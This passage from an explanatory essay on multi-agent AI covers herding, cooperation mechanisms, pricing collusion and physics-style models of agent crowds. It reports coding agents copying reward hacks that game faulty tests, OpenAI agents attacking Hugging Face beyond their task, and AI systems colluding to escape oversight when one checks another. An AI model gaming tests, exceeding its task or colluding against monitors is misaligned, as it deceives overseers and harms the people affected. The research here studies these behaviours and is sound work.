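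The rush on 1 March is harder to dismiss, but we cannot tell whether the agents were following one another or reacting in the same way to the same information. Copies of one model with similar instructions could buy together without any of them considering what the others would do. We also cannot say how far the purchases pushed the price above fundamental value, because joke cryptocurrencies have no earnings on which to base that value.

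The same company ran a second fleet from June 2026, with several hundred agents that traded mostly with play money at live prices. These agents chased trends, opening positions after sharp one-hour rises about 2.5 times as often as the frequency of such rises would suggest. Over the next four hours, the price on average barely moved. Trend-chasing could feed a bubble, but this fleet does not show it doing so, because play money cannot move a real price.

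The display also influenced the agents. The software listed the three assets that had risen most, and agents chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. A display that thousands of agents share could therefore coordinate their purchases even though nobody designed it to. An engineer's choice of how many assets to list may influence the crowd more than the agents' strategies do.

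### A cheat in the shared record

Agents learn more than prices from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied programming agents that could see their teammates' work. Reward hacking means getting a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

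When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of a teammate's example. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and this sentence alone led many agents to cheat. Vaid therefore planted records that differed only in how many accepted cheats they contained.

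| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

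Cheating spreads for a different reason than a bubble does. In the forecasting market, an agent gains by following the crowd because the crowd moves the price. When agents cheat on code, each one's submission passes or fails regardless of what the others submit, so there is no strategic interaction between them. The first cheat shows the others how to pass and, if the system has accepted it, that nobody will object. Each agent that copies it adds another example to the record. The agents may simply be imitating, since many copied cheats that had not worked. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. A planner that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to do so.

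Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The system labelled nothing as accepted. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

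These figures come from one programming problem. On a second problem, the planted cheat did not spread, and all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Cheating was somewhat more common in the random networks than in the tightly clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to establish that the difference was real. The experiment shows that a cheat can spread through a large network, but not how often this would happen.

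Warnings helped if they came early enough. When the honest agents in the networks warned their neighbours about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

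Agents can also carry the habit of cheating to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Only 32% did so when their first record had also been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Cheats have also spread without a researcher planting them. The technology site tbreak describes a swarm of AI research agents that had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The method went into the agents' shared library, and they cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

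The clearest case outside an experiment is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents in July 2026. Redwood Research quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that the peers' influence may have been weaker than it looks, because the agents probably would not have found the message board they coordinated on unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The others' example may only have helped them justify what they were doing. But Redwood Research thinks some of them found the board by accident, with no earlier plan to collude.

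## Could capable enough planners agree their way out?

When everybody can foresee a loss, they can gain by agreeing to avoid it. The two farms that pump heavily earn $2,000 a season between them when they could earn $6,000, so a deal would be worth $4,000 a season. People often miss such gains because negotiations are slow, promises are hard to check and strangers do not trust one another. More capable planners should be better at spotting these gains, drafting contracts and catching cheats. AI systems may also be able to show one another their code or rewrite their own goals, which people cannot do. On this view, overused commons and unwanted races result from limited ability and will disappear once planners are capable enough.

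### Repeated play and side payments

The most familiar way out is to meet again. Suppose each farm pumps lightly as long as both always have, and pumps heavily forever once either has broken the pattern. A farm that cheats earns 5 this season and 1 in every later season, while a farm that keeps to the pattern earns 3 every time. If a farm values each season at a fraction d of the one before, keeping to the pattern pays when

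3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. The farms need no court, as long as they can see each other's pumping and never know which season will be the last.

The same strategy works in the n-user commons if d is at least (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

| Users | Smallest d that sustains the best total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Large groups therefore need very patient members. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) adds that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also creates a huge number of equilibria, many of them bad, and the players still have to settle on one. In a model where players hear about cheating through a social network, even a gradual change in conditions can suddenly shrink the largest group able to cooperate from everybody to nobody.

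Players who meet only once can use payments instead. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will deal with externalities by paying one another. For example, the farms could sign a contract under which a farm that pumps heavily pays the other 2.5. Like the water authority's fine, this makes light pumping the best response whatever the other farm does, but the money stays between the farms. Somebody still has to observe the pumping and collect the money.

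### Programs that read one another

Software may be able to do without the court. In a program game, each owner submits a program that will decide how much to pump, and each program can read the other's text first. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called their equilibria program equilibria. The simplest cooperative one uses this program:

```
If the other program is identical to this one, pump lightly.
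Otherwise, pump heavily.
```

If both owners submit it, each farm earns 3. An owner who submits anything else faces heavy pumping and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even in a single season.

The test fails unless both owners submit exactly the same text. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that any rewrite defeats it, even one that behaves identically. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs would start a chain of nested simulations, but the 1% chance ends the chain after about a hundred steps on average. The innermost simulation cooperates, and every layer above copies it.

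Another program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can find a proof, no longer than a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that two DupocBots cooperate when they meet, even though this condition looks circular. Such programs can cooperate without matching code, but their opponents must be simple enough to prove things about. According to Glass, the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code, which they had been given, and played at random.

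### Merging goals and reasoning alike

The cryptographer Wei Dai has proposed a more radical route, in which two AIs could replace their separate goals with a weighted compromise, or build a successor with that goal and hand over their resources to it. If each could check that the other had done so, neither would have to rely on the other to keep an agreement. A system that valued both farms' profits equally would pump lightly on both, just as a single owner would. People can do something similar by merging companies, but the managers and workers of the new company keep their own interests.

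Wei Dai expects that merging will be easy for AIs and that systems that can merge will outcompete those that can't. That prediction is least certain for systems like today's, whose goals, if they have any, are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. An AI could also show its partner reassuring code while running different code. Future designers might build systems whose goals are easier to inspect, and competition would give them a reason to.

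Planners who think alike might not need to change anything. Suppose each farm uses a copy of the same AI. Farm A's copy might reason that the other copy will probably make the same decision it does. If the chance of a match is p, light pumping goes with an average profit of 3p, and heavy pumping with p + 5(1 − p). Light pumping has the higher average when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what one should expect after making it. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so A should pump heavily however similar the two copies are, because A's decision does not cause B's. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the debate goes back to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick and that it gives designers little practical guidance. One common learning method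 tends to produce agents that follow causal decision theory, while other methods lead to evidential behaviour. Whether AI systems cooperate with their copies may therefore depend more on training than on intelligence.

### Why a deal that helps everyone can still fail

Two sides may be unable to reach a deal even when both could gain from one. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can make some of this loss unavoidable. For example, a buyer and a seller each value an item at some amount between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely, and each knows only their own value. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the average gain would be $16.67. No bargaining procedure can achieve this if both take part voluntarily, neither gains by misstating their value, and nobody outside subsidises them. The best possible procedure lets them trade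 only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher, for an average gain of $14.06. About 16% of the possible gain is lost, however capable the two are, because each would otherwise profit by misstating their value.

The theorem would not apply to AIs that could prove to each other how much they value the item being traded, since that information would no longer be private. But a buyer who values the item highly would rather not prove it. A seller might treat silence as a sign of a high value, which would pressure buyers to disclose, but only if disclosure is reliable.

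Even with full information, the farms still have to settle who gets how much. Suppose farm A publishes a program that will pump lightly only if farm B also pumps lightly and pays A 1.5. Farm B would earn 1.5 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts. But B could have published the same demand first. The table shows the farms' profits when each chooses between accepting any deal offered and committing to demand the larger share.

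| | B is flexible | B commits to the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| A commits to the larger share | 4.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken. Each farm wants to commit before the other, and if both commit at once, they are back where they started, with 1 each. A planner who understands this has a reason to commit early, perhaps before learning enough about the other side to choose a sensible demand. The ability to make binding commitments solved the original dilemma, but it also creates this one. Planners could avoid it by agreeing on a fair split in advance, which is easier in this example because the farms are identical. If their costs or alternatives differed, each could sincerely defend a different split as fair.

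A deal among AIs might also leave people out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that agents that cooperate with their copies do so because the other side's choice depends on their own, not out of friendliness. They would take advantage of a partner who cooperated no matter what. Suppose people release an AI because it promises to share half of whatever it later controls. If they can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, they will release either, so the AI would give up half of everything by keeping its promise and gain nothing in return. Soares adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify such a promise could probably build one that helped them without a bargain.

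This argument is strongest for an AI that no longer needs people. As long as people can withhold computers from an AI or switch it off, repeated play gives even a selfish one some reason to keep its word.

### Giving the models contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these routes on six language models. The models, prompted to maximise their own points, played four social dilemmas with two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the table, 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

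| Mechanism | Average result | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners included | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule, such as "cooperate for everyone if all players have handed me their decision, and otherwise defect". A contract sets payments between players for particular moves, as in Coase's argument. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted, and the winning proposal applied to everyone who accepted it.

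These results support the objection. Apart from the older GPT-4o, the models nearly always defected without a mechanism and usually cooperated with a contract, often explaining that this served their own interests. One good proposal was usually enough for the whole group. Selection also favoured cooperation. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, which had no contracts, copying high earners spread selfish strategies instead.

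But the software carried out every contract perfectly and at no cost, so the models only had to do the reasoning. Real groups also need someone to enforce the deal, and most have more than three members. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms except the simpler kind of reputation can support full cooperation among perfectly rational players, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The weak results for reputation show that actual players can fall well short of what the theorem allows. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

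### How well models read each other, and how much they need to see

Program equilibrium requires agents that can understand one another's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a fully cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names didn't reveal their behavior, and 84% when the researchers scrambled almost every label in the code. That accuracy is good enough to be useful, but a contract that one party misreads about one time in eight would be unreliable.

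In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play for them and could revise these after seeing their opponent's last version. Some copies had instructions to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simulated population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the score-maximisers took over, so being able to see each other's code made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it. The programs also examined their opponents' code less after the first round, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents moved towards simple reciprocal strategies based on past moves, mostly relying on repeated play instead of program equilibrium.

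Real systems will rarely have access to all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight simple programs that received only partial information about their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The transparency threshold fell to 0.14 when the required probability was 50%, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

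The exact thresholds mean little outside this set of programs. The outcomes for a few pairs depend on an unsolved problem in logic, and under one of the two possible answers there is no single threshold. Still, a small increase in what AI systems know about one another might change their behaviour abruptly, which would make it hard to extrapolate from earlier tests.

Monitoring is the remaining route, and *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares it directly with greater capability. In one simulation, agents reported private information to a group, and some could gain by lying. Auditing a tenth of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was 13.5 percentage points better than giving the agents more accurate information without audits. When auditors could not tell true reports from false ones, penalties of any size had no effect. That result is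 almost built into the simulation, because a penalty can only follow a detected violation, but penalties under a treaty also depend on detection.

Han also found that stronger models can make some institutions unnecessary. Rules for sorting and updating information added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three tests, apparently because it could do that work itself. But when different agents held different clues, a small model with a rule for pooling them beat a much larger model without the rule by 58 percentage points, because the larger model could not make up for clues it never received. We still do not know how real models respond to audits when lying would benefit them, because the two Han tested reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

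### When the agreement is the problem

Cooperation among planners benefits everyone only if everyone affected is a party to it. Suppose the eleven competing sellers from the market example escape their social dilemma by forming a cartel and together supplying only as much as a single seller would. Their earnings more than triple, but the buyers' gains fall from 6,050 to 1,800. The repeated-play formula also applies here, so sellers with d above 0.77 could sustain the cartel without a contract.

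*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can find such arrangements by trial and error. The programs set prices in a simulated market, kept a record of recent prices and gradually favoured the choices that had earned the most. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate. They usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while, then slowly returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues regard this punishment as the mark of genuine collusion, since high prices alone might only mean that the programs had learned badly.

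Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four. But the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would take a real shop a long time. Language models can skip much of this learning because they start with some understanding of prices and rivals. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues describe their study as the first experimental test of whether language models collude without instructions to do so.

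*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. In such a market, most standard learning programs end up with prices near cost. Pairs of language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round and saw the full recent history, including their rival's prices. Their prices moved towards the competitive level when they saw only summaries and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds. When the researchers mixed two kinds of agent, one sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win back customers.

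A regulator who read only the agents' instructions could therefore miss the cause of the high prices. The result is also useful to firms and regulators trying to prevent high prices, since changing the information agents receive may be easier than changing their goals. Differences between agents may help too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because the impatient ones have more to gain by undercutting.

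Developers face a similar problem when they use one AI to check another. If both systems do better by staying quiet, their cooperation makes the check fail. Duclaux and colleagues treat the cooperation in their experiments as a model of this danger. The transparency that would help AI systems avoid a race could also help them escape oversight.

### Is a thousand copies one planner?

OpenAI's agents organised themselves unprompted in July 2026, which is good evidence that AI systems can work as a team. It is much weaker evidence that systems with conflicting goals will reach a deal in a social dilemma. The agents were mostly copies of one another, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and OpenAI has sometimes trained its models alongside other agents, encouraging them to achieve objectives together.

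Whether copies count as one planner or many depends mainly on their goals. If two rival farms each use a copy of the same model to maximise their own profit, the payoff table is the same as it would be for two strangers. A thousand copies that care only about the success of one shared task face no social dilemma, because a copy that stops working so that the others can succeed gives up nothing it values.

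Sharing a goal does not solve every problem. A hundred identical agents would still all go to El Farol or all stay at home unless a lottery assigned them different choices, and they would tend to make the same errors. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, adds that copying weakens reputation, because an operator can replace an agent with a bad record with a fresh one. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organisations that run the agents accountable.

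Current models with separate goals do not seem to cooperate just because they are copies. Four copies of the same model drained the shared energy reserve, and six copies of Qwen3-14B produced a bubble every time. The match-ups in *CoopEval* included models playing against themselves, and without a mechanism most models defected almost every time. Agents have no reason to treat another agent as a copy if they do not know it is one, so telling them would be a fairer test of cooperation through similar reasoning.

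### Coalitions as the new players

Even if capable planners can merge or sign binding contracts, they might not all do so, and the commons shows why. Eleven separate users earn 100 each. If two of them merge, they act as one user among ten and earn 119 between them, down from 200. The merged pair takes less because it now counts the damage each member does to the other, and the nine outsiders respond by taking more. A merger leaves its members better off only if at least ten of the eleven join.

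If exactly ten join, the commons has two users, the merger and the one outsider. Each earns 1,600, but the merger has to split its share ten ways, so its members get only 160 each. The outsider will join only for at least 1,600, which would leave at most 2,000 of the possible 3,600 for the other ten, or 200 each. Everyone could gain from this deal, but it recreates the original trap, because each user would much rather be the last to sign than one of the first ten. A contract that took effect only if all eleven signed would remove the advantage of waiting, provided everyone believed that the others would abandon the deal if one refused.

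Partial agreements can still do a lot of good. Two coalitions sharing the commons lose only 11% of its value, compared with 69% for eleven separate users. But larger players can also fight larger wars. In the 1880s the European powers agreed on rules for dividing Africa, without consulting Africans, and 30 years later they were at war with one another. Each coalition is still a planner facing other planners, with its own private information, demands and reasons to commit first.

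This process stops only if a single coalition includes every planner and holds together. It would then have no rival to race or bargain with, and what happened to everyone outside it would depend on its goals.

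## Which complex-systems models still hold when the parts plan?

Unless one coalition absorbs every planner, we will want to predict what several of them do together, but many of the available models assume parts that follow fixed rules. Researchers disagree about how much planning changes such models. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* that more intelligent agents make a system more complex, but also that complete rationality might remove the complexity, because every player would choose the option with the best worst case. That choice makes sense when one side's gain is the other's loss, but rational players in a stag hunt may well hunt the stag, even though hunting hare has the better worst case.

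We can test each model by replacing its rule-following components with strategic planners, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the aggregate result survives. Planners need goals, which many rule-based models don't specify, so the outcome of the test can depend on the payoffs we add. A weak form of Schelling's segregation result probably survives, since foresight would change the clusters without removing them.

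### Random traders in an auction

The test also works in reverse, by removing planning from a market. After the 1987 stock market crash, the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course in which students wrote trading programs. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the students wanted to compete against a program from their teachers, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one line of code that chose prices at random.

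The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers announce prices at any time and trade as soon as a bid meets an offer. Each buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and what the item was worth to that buyer. Each seller's program asked for a random amount between the seller's cost and $200. The programs could not lose money, but they did not learn, remember anything or look for a better deal. They still captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, as the students had done trading by hand, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this.

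They published the work in 1993. The table, from Niu and Parsons's *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), shows the percentage of possible gains that traders captured in five markets with different supply and demand.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
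| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

A simplified auction shows how the rules limit the losses from random bidding. Suppose the highest bidder wins an item that cost the seller nothing. One buyer values it at $100 and a great many others value it at $50. Someone in the crowd will bid almost $50, so the $100 buyer loses the item about half the time. Each of these mistakes wastes $50 of value, for an average loss of $25. If the crowd values the item at $90, mistakes happen 90% of the time but waste only $10 each, so the average loss is $9. It is also $9 if the crowd values the item at $10, because a mistake then wastes $90 but happens only 10% of the time. The average loss is never more than a quarter of the possible gain, and Sunder reports that it falls further when sellers also name prices.

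Critics have since narrowed the result. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, show that random traders' prices do not settle down. The standard deviation within a trading period was typically 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people, while a program with a simple form of learning reached 1.74. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that even the average price can miss the equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), Gode and Sunder themselves noted that random traders' individual profits were further from the equilibrium than people's. The auction therefore secures most of the total gain even with random traders, but a stable price and the expected division of the gain require some learning.

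Gjerstad and Shachat also object that the ban on losses is a fact about the traders rather than a market rule, because no organiser knows what an item is worth to each buyer. Without the ban, traders captured less than half of the gains in the fourth market. This is a good objection to the claim that the institution alone produces the result. It matters less for the substitution test, because planners refuse losing trades anyway. The main exception is a planner who pays more than an item is worth to resell it, as in a bubble, but Gode and Sunder's market did not allow resale.

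Planners pose a different problem because they may hold out for a better price. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman found that a learning program can discover strategies that beat simple random ones, so planners would have reason to abandon random bidding. In a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex-systems research, the winning program waited for others to negotiate and then grabbed the deal.

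Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, simulated 20 traders, some of whom used this waiting strategy. Prices settled as long as fewer than half the traders waited. When half or more waited, the market collapsed unless the waiting traders were split equally between buyers and sellers. But the waiting traders never made an offer even when no one else did, which a planner would see as a reason to make one.

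Holding out for a better price wastes the largest share of the possible gain in small markets. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a buyer and a seller lose at least about 16% of that gain, while two of Gode and Sunder's random traders would eventually capture all of it if they could keep bidding. In large markets the loss from holding out nearly disappears, because no trader has much influence on the price.

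### The Lucas critique

Some regularities disappear when a policy relies on them, because people react to the policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models governments used to plan economic policy.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products and hire more workers. For years, inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the figures finds that unemployment reliably equals 6% minus half the inflation rate. This implies that 6% inflation would hold unemployment at 3%, so the government raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. The table shows the unemployment that follows.

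| Year of the policy | People always expect 2% | People expect last year's rate | People understand the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The economist's line is right only if people never change their expectations. People who expect last year's inflation rate to continue are fooled for one year. Planners who believe the government's announcement aren't fooled at all, so they get higher inflation without any extra jobs. More data from the earlier years would not have helped, because the line already fitted those years well. Lucas argued that such a line depends on how people made decisions under the old policy, and that a new policy gives them a reason to decide differently.

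An equation that includes expectations should hold for longer, but it can also fail. If inflation becomes more volatile, firms will learn to ignore most price rises, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation will create fewer jobs.

Other regularities get stronger once people know about them. In the dialogue on complex systems, Habryka mentions the story that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held up partly because chip makers used it to set their targets. A company that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule has good reason to keep to it too. We can often predict the result of the substitution test by asking whether knowing the pattern gives each participant a reason to depart from it.

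### Epidemics among careful people

In the standard epidemic model, people mix at the same rate no matter how many are ill. Suppose each case would cause two others in a population without immunity. We can model people's caution by dividing the transmission rate by 1 + kI, where I is the share of people currently infected and k measures how strongly people respond. With k = 100, transmission halves when 1% of people are infected.

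| Response | Highest share infected at once | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 80% |
| Transmission halves when 5% are infected | 3.3% | 55% |
| Transmission halves when 1% are infected | 0.9% | 51% |

Selfish planners would behave roughly like this, because staying at home is worth the trouble only when the risk of infection is high. The threshold for an outbreak stays the same, because people have little reason to be careful when almost nobody is ill. The disease still spreads if each case causes more than one other. Without a vaccine, the epidemic can't end for good until half the population is immune, since it would return whenever people relaxed.

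The size of the peak and the timing change greatly. In the last row, if each illness lasts a week, the epidemic must last more than a year, because so few people are ill at once. Planners also respond to what they expect. They may be more careful if a vaccine is due next month, and less careful if they think they will catch the disease eventually anyway. Lucas's objection therefore applies to a curve fitted to last year's behaviour.

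### Bank runs without a queue

In a simple rule-based model of a bank run, each depositor withdraws when the queue at the bank reaches a certain length, so the run builds up person by person. Planners can run without seeing a queue. Suppose a depositor who withdraws gets $100 for certain, while one who stays gets $110 if the bank survives and $60 if too many others withdraw and it fails. If everybody knows exactly how many withdrawals the bank can survive, there are two equilibria, one where everybody stays and one where everybody runs. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig analysed this problem in 1983, but their model does not predict which equilibrium will occur.

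Economists later found that a little private uncertainty can determine whether a bank run happens. Suppose each depositor has a slightly different estimate of the bank's strength and withdraws if it is below some cutoff. A depositor exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates, so any share of withdrawals from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. Staying gains $10 if the bank survives and loses $40 if it fails, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20%. The cutoff is therefore the strength at which a bank can survive withdrawals by up to 80% of its depositors. A bank that could survive withdrawals by only 75% suffers a run, even though it would have survived if everyone had stayed.

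The planners' version still has a threshold, but it is a level of bank strength rather than a queue length, and it depends on the payoffs. If insurance raises the payment after a failure from $60 to $95, the cutoff falls from 80% to 33%. The run also happens all at once, so a calm morning at the bank is little evidence that no run is coming. Clear public news can bring back both equilibria, because depositors then know what the others have heard.

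### Planning against a crowd

With a million planners, nobody can model each of the others. Mean-field games, which two groups of mathematicians developed independently around 2006, instead have each planner respond to the crowd as a whole. Physicists similarly replace the pull of many particles with an average. In a solution to the game, the planners' best responses to the crowd behavior they expect must produce that same behavior.

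For example, suppose a large meeting is scheduled for 8:00 but begins only when three-quarters of the members have arrived. Members don't want to be late or to sit waiting, so each aims for a time halfway between 8:00 and the start they expect. Because of random delays, it takes until six minutes after that time for three-quarters of them to arrive. If everyone expects the meeting to start at 8:00, it starts at 8:06. If they expect 8:06, they aim for 8:03, and it starts at 8:09. Their expectation is correct only if they expect 8:12, because they then aim for 8:06 and the meeting starts six minutes later. Planners who understand one another expect 8:12 from the beginning, so the meeting starts 12 minutes late every time.

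Problems that unfold over time require two equations. One is solved forward in time and describes how the crowd moves, and the other is solved backward from the end and gives each planner's best plan. The physicist's method still works, but the crowd's current movement depends on what people expect to happen later.

The method works best when planners are numerous, similar and each too small to affect the crowd alone. It suits commuters better than a handful of AI developers, each of which can change the whole race. It also gives a more definite answer when people prefer to avoid crowds. If they prefer to be where others are, several crowd patterns may be consistent with everyone's plans, and the theory may not predict which one will form.

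### A thousand language models and a magnet

Language-model agents allow a more direct test because they are far more capable than the parts of an ordinary physics model. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how groups of these agents come to agree. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. Half of the agents started with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

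Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. An agent then chose A with a probability of about

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Each model has its own β, though it also varies with the size of the group. The same formula describes atoms in a simple model of a ferromagnet, where each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others and heat disturbs it.

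If 60% of the others have chosen A, an agent with a β of 0.5 chooses A 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. With a β of 4, the agent chooses A 83% of the time, so the majority grows. A majority can grow only if β is above 1. Complete agreement needs a higher β, because agents occasionally go against even a unanimous group. With a β of 2, each agent does this 1.8% of the time, which means about one dissenter in a group of 50 but 18 in a group of 1,000. To keep the expected number of dissenters below about one, β has to exceed half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

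For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model followed the law. In the earlier version, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit it and sometimes went against small majorities.

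But the agents had nothing to plan for. As ScienceAlert points out, there was no correct answer, reward or practical consequence. Some experts doubt that language models have any interests of their own, and the prompt didn't give them a goal either. The experiment therefore shows that a law from physics can describe capable models, but it doesn't show that the law can describe models acting strategically.

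The magnet model has no payoffs, so how planners would behave depends on the ones we add. If agents earned points for choosing the same option as most others, following the majority would be the best response, and the group would probably agree even faster. If they earned points for being in the minority, as in the El Farol bar problem, planners would avoid options they expected to be popular, and the formula would fail.

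*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) added points for matching when pairs of agents each chose one of two words. Agents remembered their last five meetings. The researchers simulated the largest groups using choice probabilities taken from the real models. Small groups could settle on either word, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word, as a mean-field calculation predicted. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

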